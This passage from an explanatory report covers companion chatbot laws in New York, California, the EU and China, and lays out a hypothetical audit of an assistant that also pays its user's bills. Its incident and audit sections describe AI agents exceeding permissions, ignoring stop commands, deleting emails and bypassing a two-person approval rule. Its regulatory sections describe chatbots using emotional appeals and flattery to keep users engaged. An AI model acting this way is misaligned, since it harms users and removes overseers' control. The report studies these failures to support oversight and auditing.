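The result is more troubling if she said last week that she wanted to hurt herself. California's definition of memory excludes information that a company needs to keep a child safe, so the chatbot could follow up. New York's twelve-hour rule has no such exception. However, Article 48 says it doesn't supersede Article 47, which requires reasonable efforts to address thoughts of suicide, and a company could argue that this allows the chatbot to follow up. The attorney general can make rules under the new law and should clarify whether it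 does, before a company decides it is safer for its chatbot not to ask.

New York and California both bar a companion chatbot from answering a user's goodnight with "Don't go yet. I'll be lonely, and nobody understands you like I do." The reply claims an emotion and a special bond, and it is plainly an emotional appeal. New York's test covers what the chatbot does "at any point", so a single such message could be enough for a violation there. In California, a company that had taken reasonable measures to prevent the message might have a defence.

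New York's law is therefore clear about the reply that most resembles manipulation but not about ordinary help with an essay. That uncertainty could be expensive, because the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation and the law doesn't define whether violations are counted by feature, user or reply. If they are counted by reply, forty flattering comments to one teenager could bring penalties of up to $1 million. California's penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

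### Age checks and what they cost adults

New York allows the twelve features only if the user is not a known minor and the company has used an approved method to determine that she isn't a minor. The company therefore can't provide them to an adult who has never gone through an age check.

From January, a companion app must not remember a New York resident's job interview overnight, or ask how she feels about it, until the company has established that she is an adult. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough, because a company may rely on a user's own word only when she says she is a minor.

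The law limits how intrusive an age check can be. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks take effect, a company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company must use the information only to determine the user's age and then delete it immediately, unless another law requires otherwise.

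California lets companies either obtain a user's age bracket from her device's operating system or app store, or skip the check and treat every user as a child. A company that skips the check may relax the default settings only for users it actually knows to be adults. An adult who dislikes age checks could then be limited to two hours a day.

Some companies estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI moves users into a teenage version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. Suppose a company has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and such a system is right 95 per cent of the time for both groups. It would put 45,000 adults in the children's version and leave 5,000 minors in the adult one. The company could correct most of the errors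 affecting adults by offering them another check, but the misclassified minors have little reason to report the mistake.

### The dispute over New York's law

Supporters of Article 48 want to remove the features that make children attached to chatbots, instead of warning them about the features. At the signing, Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (The Straits Times, *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*). The advocacy group Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. According to The Indian Express, Hochul's office cited the group's finding that 72 per cent of teenagers have used an AI companion and 52 per cent use one regularly.

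Those figures show how many teenagers the law could affect, but not how many have been harmed by companion chatbots. The best experiments on warm chatbots, and on chatbots that appeal to users to stay when they say goodbye, recruited only adults. Both features influenced adults and would probably influence teenagers too, but nobody has measured how strongly in similar experiments.

Critics object to the law's wording, which does not define "flattery" or "personal opinions". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", quoted in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The industry group Tech:NYC fears that children will lose tools that help them learn. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against earlier versions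 of the bill, the Business Council predicted that they would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools.

The prediction is too strong for the final law, because a chatbot can explain algebra without any of the twelve features. But a company that can't tell what counts as flattery may exclude minors altogether, which would have much the same effect.

The second objection is that adults must prove their age to keep features as ordinary as memory. Supporters can reply that a ban protects few children if it depends on them admitting their age. That is a good argument for checking age before a chatbot plays a girlfriend, but a much weaker one for checking it before a chatbot remembers a user's job interview.

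The supporters have the better case on simulated relationships, emotional appeals and secrecy, but the critics are more convincing on opinions, flattery and memory. California's wording suggests how New York's attorney general could narrow the law, for example by defining flattery as praise out of proportion to the context and exempting memories that a user has asked the chatbot to keep.

### Leaving and dependence

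China has the most direct rule on letting users leave. Article 19 of its measures requires providers to offer users a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond, and Article 8 bans content that encourages suicide or contains verbal abuse.

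In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules under which providers could not make dependence a design goal or obstruct users who wanted to leave, and had to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. A convenient exit would help users who can't find out how to leave, but it would do less for those who find the button and then read a plea to stay, unless the authorities treat the plea as an obstacle.

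In the United States, laws against chatbots pressuring users not to leave mostly protect children. New York's ban on emotional appeals covers pleas to stay, and California bars chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. Neither of New York's companion chatbot laws stops a chatbot from pleading with a user to stay once the company has established that the user is an adult.

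None of the New York or California laws requires companies to give departing users a copy of their conversations. Under one California rule, a company that has notified a parent of a child's suicide risk must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the child's account during that time, which can delay the child's exit. The records could matter to the child's family or a court, but the child may want them deleted. In the European Union, the GDPR gives users of any age a general right to obtain their data and, with exceptions, to have it deleted.

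### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU has no companion law, but Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and, unlike the oversight duties in Article 14, doesn't depend on a system being high-risk. Four things must be true of a system before it breaks the main rule:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
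- Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

The last condition, significant harm, excludes most of what researchers have measured. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, even the most effective appeal to stay after a user said goodbye delayed people by less than a minute and a half. It arguably impaired their decision to leave, but such a short delay isn't significant harm. A companion that persuaded a user to stop taking her medication because "we don't need doctors" would be a much clearer case of it.

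The threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because harm can build up over time. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm. They also consider the harm's severity and duration and the person's vulnerability. A chatbot's nightly appeals over a year might qualify if they caused a user to lose sleep and then her job. The guidelines don't bind courts, and proving that the appeals caused the loss would be hard, for the same reason that heavy use and loneliness are hard to separate.

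A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely. Loneliness isn't on that list, so a lonely adult with a good job and no disability may have to rely on the first ban. Neither ban requires the company to have intended the harm, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

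### Risk assessment and audit

Most companion chatbot laws leave the public to rely on a company's own claim that it complies. SB 1119 is an exception. Before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot in California, it must assess the risks to children, describe how it tested for them, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The statute requires this assessment before each such release, not annually as some summaries say, which suits a product whose behaviour can change suddenly with a new model.

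An outside auditor must then check whether the company follows the law. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's first release if that is later, and further audits follow every two years. The company also needs an audit before it releases a change that it judged riskier for children in its own assessment.

The company must send the attorney general a summary of the audit and publish a shorter one. The full report stays confidential, though the attorney general can obtain it for cause. Parents will therefore see only the company's own shorter summary. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, and these probably include the makers of many specialist companion apps.

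The law contains two versions of the audit rules, and a separate bill, AB 1405, determines which applies. Both versions require an independent outside auditor. Only one version sets detailed rules for that independence, such as a ban on financial interests between the auditor and the company, and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

By January 2028, companies must test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. This smaller duty may prove more useful, because a parental control does little good if nobody can find it, and an audit of documents might never reveal that problem.

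### The states' suits against OpenAI

States can also act without a companion law. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each state filed a separate case in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska were among the twelve states with companion laws, and none of those three laws had taken effect.

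The states rely on general consumer protection law. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, they allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe for young people while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged unhealthy relationships. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also claim OpenAI created a public nuisance, and that they want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes in how ChatGPT treats young users.

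OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for teenagers and would keep improving them. Some of the allegations may predate the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The company also supported SB 1119. No court had established the allegations when the states filed, and Taylor and colleagues still called them allegations on 4 December.

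The suits could matter more for adults than the new statutes do, because consumer law protects people of any age from misleading claims. But a state has to prove that OpenAI misled people or created a nuisance, whereas under Article 48 it would only have to show that a chatbot had a banned feature.

### Who is protected, and when

| Stage | Protection | Law | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Notice that the chatbot isn't human | New York Article 47 | All users |
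| Entry | The same notice, if people could be misled | California SB 243 | All users |
| Entry | Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Ten other state laws; EU AI Act, unless it is obvious | All users |
| Entry | Risk assessment before release | California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Under-18s |
| Continuing use | Repeated notice at least every three hours | New York Article 47 | All users |
| Continuing use | Referral to crisis help | All twelve states | All users |
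| Continuing use | None of the twelve barred features | New York Article 48, from January 2027 | Minors, and anyone not shown to be an adult |
| Continuing use | Memory and notifications off, time limits | California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Under-18s, or everyone if the company doesn't check ages |
| Continuing use | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | EU AI Act, Article 5 | All users |
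| Continuing use | Prompt response to risks | China's measures, Article 13 | All users |
| Exit | A convenient way to leave | China's measures, Article 19 | All users |
| Exit | No emotional appeals to stay | New York Article 48, from January 2027 | Minors, and anyone not shown to be an adult |
| Exit | No discouraging breaks | California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Under-18s, or everyone if the company doesn't check ages |
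| Exit | A copy of personal data, and deletion with exceptions | GDPR | All users |

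## Auditing an assistant that both acts and keeps company

Suppose a company sells a personal assistant that pays its users' bills, answers their mail and talks with them every evening. One user is a widower who spends two hours a night with it. He is its principal and its only overseer, since nobody else sees its approval requests. He also uses it as a companion, and should be free to leave. An auditor who tested the payments and the conversations separately might pass both without learning how one affects the other. The product and its audit figures are invented.

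### Why affection might loosen scrutiny

One evening the widower talks about his late wife for an hour. Then the assistant writes, "I hate to think of you in a cold house. Shall I renew your boiler cover? It's £240." He says yes. If he had read the same request in a plain confirmation box on Monday morning, he might have remembered paying £160 last year.

The conversation could have affected his answer in several ways. He may assume that an assistant that is kind to him is also careful with his money. He may also find it awkward to refuse. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) suggests that declining a companion's message may feel more like a rebuff than like switching off a feature. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that can detect when its user is lonely or tired can choose the moments when he is easiest to sway.

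Warmth can also make the assistant worse at its job. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to write more warmly, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. If the widower writes sadly that he must have paid the gas bill already, a warm assistant may agree when he hasn't. The study tested facts, conspiracy theories and medical advice, so the effect on bills is a guess.

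### The direct evidence is thin

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who are attached to an assistant approve its payments more often. The closest evidence comes from Feng, Xiao and Shen's interviews with ten women. All had built or modified AI companions, many of which could also use tools, and nine described theirs as romantic partners. One worked hard to connect an email account so that her companion could write to human pen pals without her having to read the letters. Another deleted much of her written instructions at her companion's "strong suggestion".

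But a third woman, whose companion ordered takeaways, still confirmed the spending herself, and a fourth made hers read-only after it altered files on her computer. Affection can evidently lead people to relax some limits, but it doesn't stop them from keeping or tightening others. The interviews can't show how often either happens, because they cover ten volunteers from one social media platform and have no comparison group.

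In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A randomly chosen group got the same answers in a friendlier style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the friendlier style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it, although the data are consistent with a multiplier anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.9.

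Warmth had no significant effect on whether people looked anything up or on how many questions they got right. It raised agreement nearly as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the result for right answers fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may have made people more likely to agree in general. The participants were answering trivia questions and had spent only about twenty minutes with the chatbot, so the effect on a decision about a payment after months of conversation could be larger or smaller.

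Other studies offer mixed evidence. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with a human and a language model. They trusted the model more and complied with its requests at a rate of 46 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the human. But they believed both partners were human, whereas the widower knows he is talking to software. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of charitable giving with 360 participants, a chatbot's personality changed how people felt but had no direct effect on what they donated.

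If attached users do check less, the reason may be the assistant's reliability rather than their affection for it. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners and found that 31.8 per cent pay an agent less attention after it has performed reliably several times, although the survey didn't involve companionship. Trust doesn't always end scrutiny. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants with high trust in an AI system still chose to check or reject its help in 172 of 217 trials. They chose to delegate fully in the other 45, compared with only 3 of 175 trials at low trust.

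### Twelve kinds of failure

An auditor can use records of past failures to work out what else to look for. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents in which an AI system failed someone who used or encountered it. They began with 3,754 entries in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as of 17 June 2026. They searched for known product names, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and found 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates, read the source reports, and excluded another 255 records, just over half of them because the system didn't meet their definition of an agent, which is broad enough to include chatbots that only talk.

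Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the cases, then grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with twelve kinds of failure in three stages. They also coded autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and high if the system took the lead. The counts add up to more than 695 because one incident can involve several failures. The last column gives a hypothetical example of each failure in the widower's assistant.

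| Stage | Failure | Cases | Low / high autonomy | In the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During use | Unclear role | 88 | 63 / 25 | His landlord thinks he wrote the email himself |
| During use | Unclear source | 224 | 184 / 40 | He can't tell where a quoted price came from |
| During use | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 / 19 | It cancels a subscription overnight without showing him |
| During use | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 / 36 | He can't keep it out of his mail without switching it off |
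| During use | Boundary violation | 261 | 170 / 91 | He asks what boiler cover costs, and it buys some |
| When wrong | Undetected failure | 152 | 114 / 38 | It pays a neighbour's electricity bill for months |
| When wrong | No time to intervene | 60 | 6 / 54 | He sees a payment only after it has gone |
| When wrong | Failed stop or handover | 42 | 25 / 17 | He types "stop", and it keeps sending emails |
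| When wrong | No effective repair | 42 | 22 / 20 | It permanently deletes his wife's old emails |
| Over time | Drifting behaviour | 56 | 43 / 13 | It flatters him a little more each month |
| Over time | Overextended authority | 44 | 16 / 28 | It still uses access he gave it for one tax return |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 / 5 | He stops ringing friends, or stops reading his bills |

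The dependency category combines emotional dependence with the loss of supervision. One of its cases is a 14-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion, withdrew from his family and friends, and died by suicide in 2024. Another is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged. The widower's assistant could make him dependent in both ways, but none of the dependency cases Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe involves a companion that also ran its user's affairs.

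### Why 49 and 5 are not rates

Dependency appears in 49 of the 453 low-autonomy incidents (11 per cent) and 5 of the 242 high-autonomy ones (2 per cent). It would be a mistake to conclude that an assistant that acts is less likely to make its user dependent. Those percentages are shares of reported failures, while a rate also requires the number of people who used the systems:

**rate = people harmed ÷ people who used the system**

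Suppose 50 million people used the low-autonomy systems and 2 million used the high-autonomy ones. The rates would be about 1 and 2.5 per million users, so the high-autonomy systems would look worse. Nobody knows how many people actually use each kind.

The counts of people harmed are also unreliable. Newspapers report deaths but not everyday harms, such as a man no longer reading his gas bills. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so users have had less time to become dependent. The researchers also checked 280 random entries that their search had missed and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the two databases would hold roughly 230 more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how common any of the failures is.

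### Seven steps and their standards

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently depending on how much it does between points of user involvement, so the auditor should test the finished product. She should also set her standards before seeing any results. The percentages in this table are examples, and another auditor might reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Step | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails |
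|---|---|---|
| Map who controls what | A named person can explain and change each setting | Nobody knows who chose a setting, or the assistant can change its own limits |
| Inspect the limits | The bank or the software blocks every forbidden action she tries | A forbidden action goes through, or a payment limit exists only as an instruction |
| Sample records | Each action has a permission behind it, and its user agrees | A payment or email has no permission or no record |
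| Test a stop | Nothing new starts after the stop, and the user can still talk to the assistant | A payment or email starts after the stop |
| Test a farewell | The whole interval for replies that press the user to stay is below 1% | The whole interval is above 1% |
| Interview users | Users can refuse requests comfortably, and warm wording adds less than 5 points to approvals of bad payments | Users approve payments to avoid upsetting the assistant, or warm wording adds more than 5 points |
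| Decide | A named executive accepts the findings and sets dates for repairs and retests | The company lets a good result in one step cancel a failure in another |

If an interval includes the standard, the test has decided nothing and the auditor needs more results.

### Control, limits and records

The widower is in both layers that Gaube and colleagues distinguish, so the auditor has to find out who else could notice a mistake. She lists who sets the payment limits and the tone and timing of the requests, and asks whether the software that times them can read what he said that evening. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) points out that a relationship with an AI always involves its developer, whose goals may differ from the user's. If the company earns commission on boiler cover, she should list that too.

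Next she has to find out which limits the software enforces. Feng, Xiao and Shen read the code of twelve open-source projects, including companions, assistants and components for building them. One companion's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye. In another, the model has to produce a special marker to stay silent, and the program sends anything else to the user's phone. A user can't tell these arrangements apart by chatting. The researchers didn't run the programs, so the auditor should also try forbidden actions herself, for example by asking the assistant to exceed its payment limit in the middle of an affectionate conversation.

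She should also check whether the assistant can use someone else's authority. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve certain changes. If the widower's daughter has to approve payments over £500, but her approval codes arrive in a mailbox that the assistant can read, the assistant could approve those payments without her.

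From the records, she could draw 200 actions at random and add every first payment to a new payee. She could then show users what the assistant did for them and ask them to choose "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure", the options in Yan's study. A user may not have wanted an action even if it succeeded. In Pochampally's *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave an agent five everyday tasks, and they regretted letting it act without a preview even when they rated the result a success. The email task caused the sharpest drop in trust, so the sample should include emails.

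Feng, Xiao and Shen propose that users should always be able to inspect records about themselves and actions that reach other people, such as messages and purchases. The auditor can start with those and ask permission before reading the conversation around a disputed payment, so she doesn't need to read everything the widower has said about his wife.

### The stop and the farewell

The auditor sends "stop" from a phone while the assistant is halfway through a batch of payments, because a stop button that works on a computer may not work elsewhere. An alignment director at Meta tried to stop her agent from deleting her inbox, but the commands she sent from her phone failed. By the time she reached her computer, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

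She also checks that the widower can stop the payments without losing the evening conversations. If one button ends both, he may put up with bad payments to keep his companion.

For the farewell test, she sends 400 scripted goodbyes from long-standing accounts, some just after a refused payment. In the invented result, 12 replies (3 per cent) press the user to stay. The Wilson formula used for the clerk's planted errors gives an interval of (0.0348 ± 0.0174) ÷ 1.0096, or about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent.

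The assistant fails, because even the bottom of that range is above 1 per cent. The auditor couldn't have passed it under a 5 per cent standard either, because the top of the range is slightly above 5 per cent. For someone who says goodnight every evening, 3 per cent means about 11 appeals a year, with a range of about 6 to 19.

She can't conclude that anyone stayed longer, that the appeals harmed anyone or that the company intended them. The result also applies only to goodbyes like the ones she wrote. The formula assumes the 400 replies are independent, so if nine of the twelve appeals came from one account, the true uncertainty would be greater. In that case, she should check what that account's memory contains.

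### What users say and what they approve

The interviews should include people who have stopped using the assistant. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) separates emotional overreliance from seeing an AI as a social partner, because either can occur without the other. So the auditor asks users what the assistant means to them and, as a separate question, what happened the last time they tried to manage without it. Following the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, the auditor also asks what makes users check the assistant less carefully and how long that lasts.

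She should also ask whether he treats the assistant as an authority. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, treating the AI as an authority and being attached to it had the strongest links with signs of actual harm.

To find out whether warmth changes approvals, she needs an experiment. She takes 400 users who have agreed to occasional tests and sends them all the same payment request at the same hour, with no money at risk. A randomly chosen half get it in the assistant's warm voice and the rest in neutral wording. In the invented result, 140 of 200 approve the warm request (70 per cent) and 120 of 200 approve the neutral one (60 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the difference is:

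**(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who approved, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The result is 10 ± 9.3 percentage points, or about 1 to 19.

The auditor can conclude that warm wording probably increased approvals of this request, but the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point, which would hardly matter, to 19 points, which would be alarming. With about 700 users in each group, the margin of error would shrink to 5 points either way.

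She can't yet conclude that warmth reduced scrutiny. If the payment was sensible, the people who saw the warm request made the better decision more often. She has to repeat the test with payments that users should refuse, such as boiler cover that costs £80 more than last year. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of affection, because both groups had the same relationship with the assistant and only the wording differed. To test affection, she could randomly assign new users a warm or neutral companion for a month, then send everyone the same neutral request.

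### The decision

Suppose the assistant passed the first four steps. It has failed the farewell test, and the payment experiment hasn't settled whether warmth makes users approve bad payments. The auditor shouldn't approve the product as it stands, but she doesn't have to recommend withdrawing it. The assistant could keep paying regular bills to known payees while the company removes the appeals and repeats the farewell test with new scripts.

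The company can act on the payment result before the next experiment. It could show every approval request in neutral wording on a separate screen, at an hour the user has chosen, and stop the assistant from bringing up payments during the evening conversation. If warmth later turned out to be harmless, users would have lost little. If the company refuses because warm requests sell more boiler cover, the auditor should recommend removing the assistant's power to make payments.
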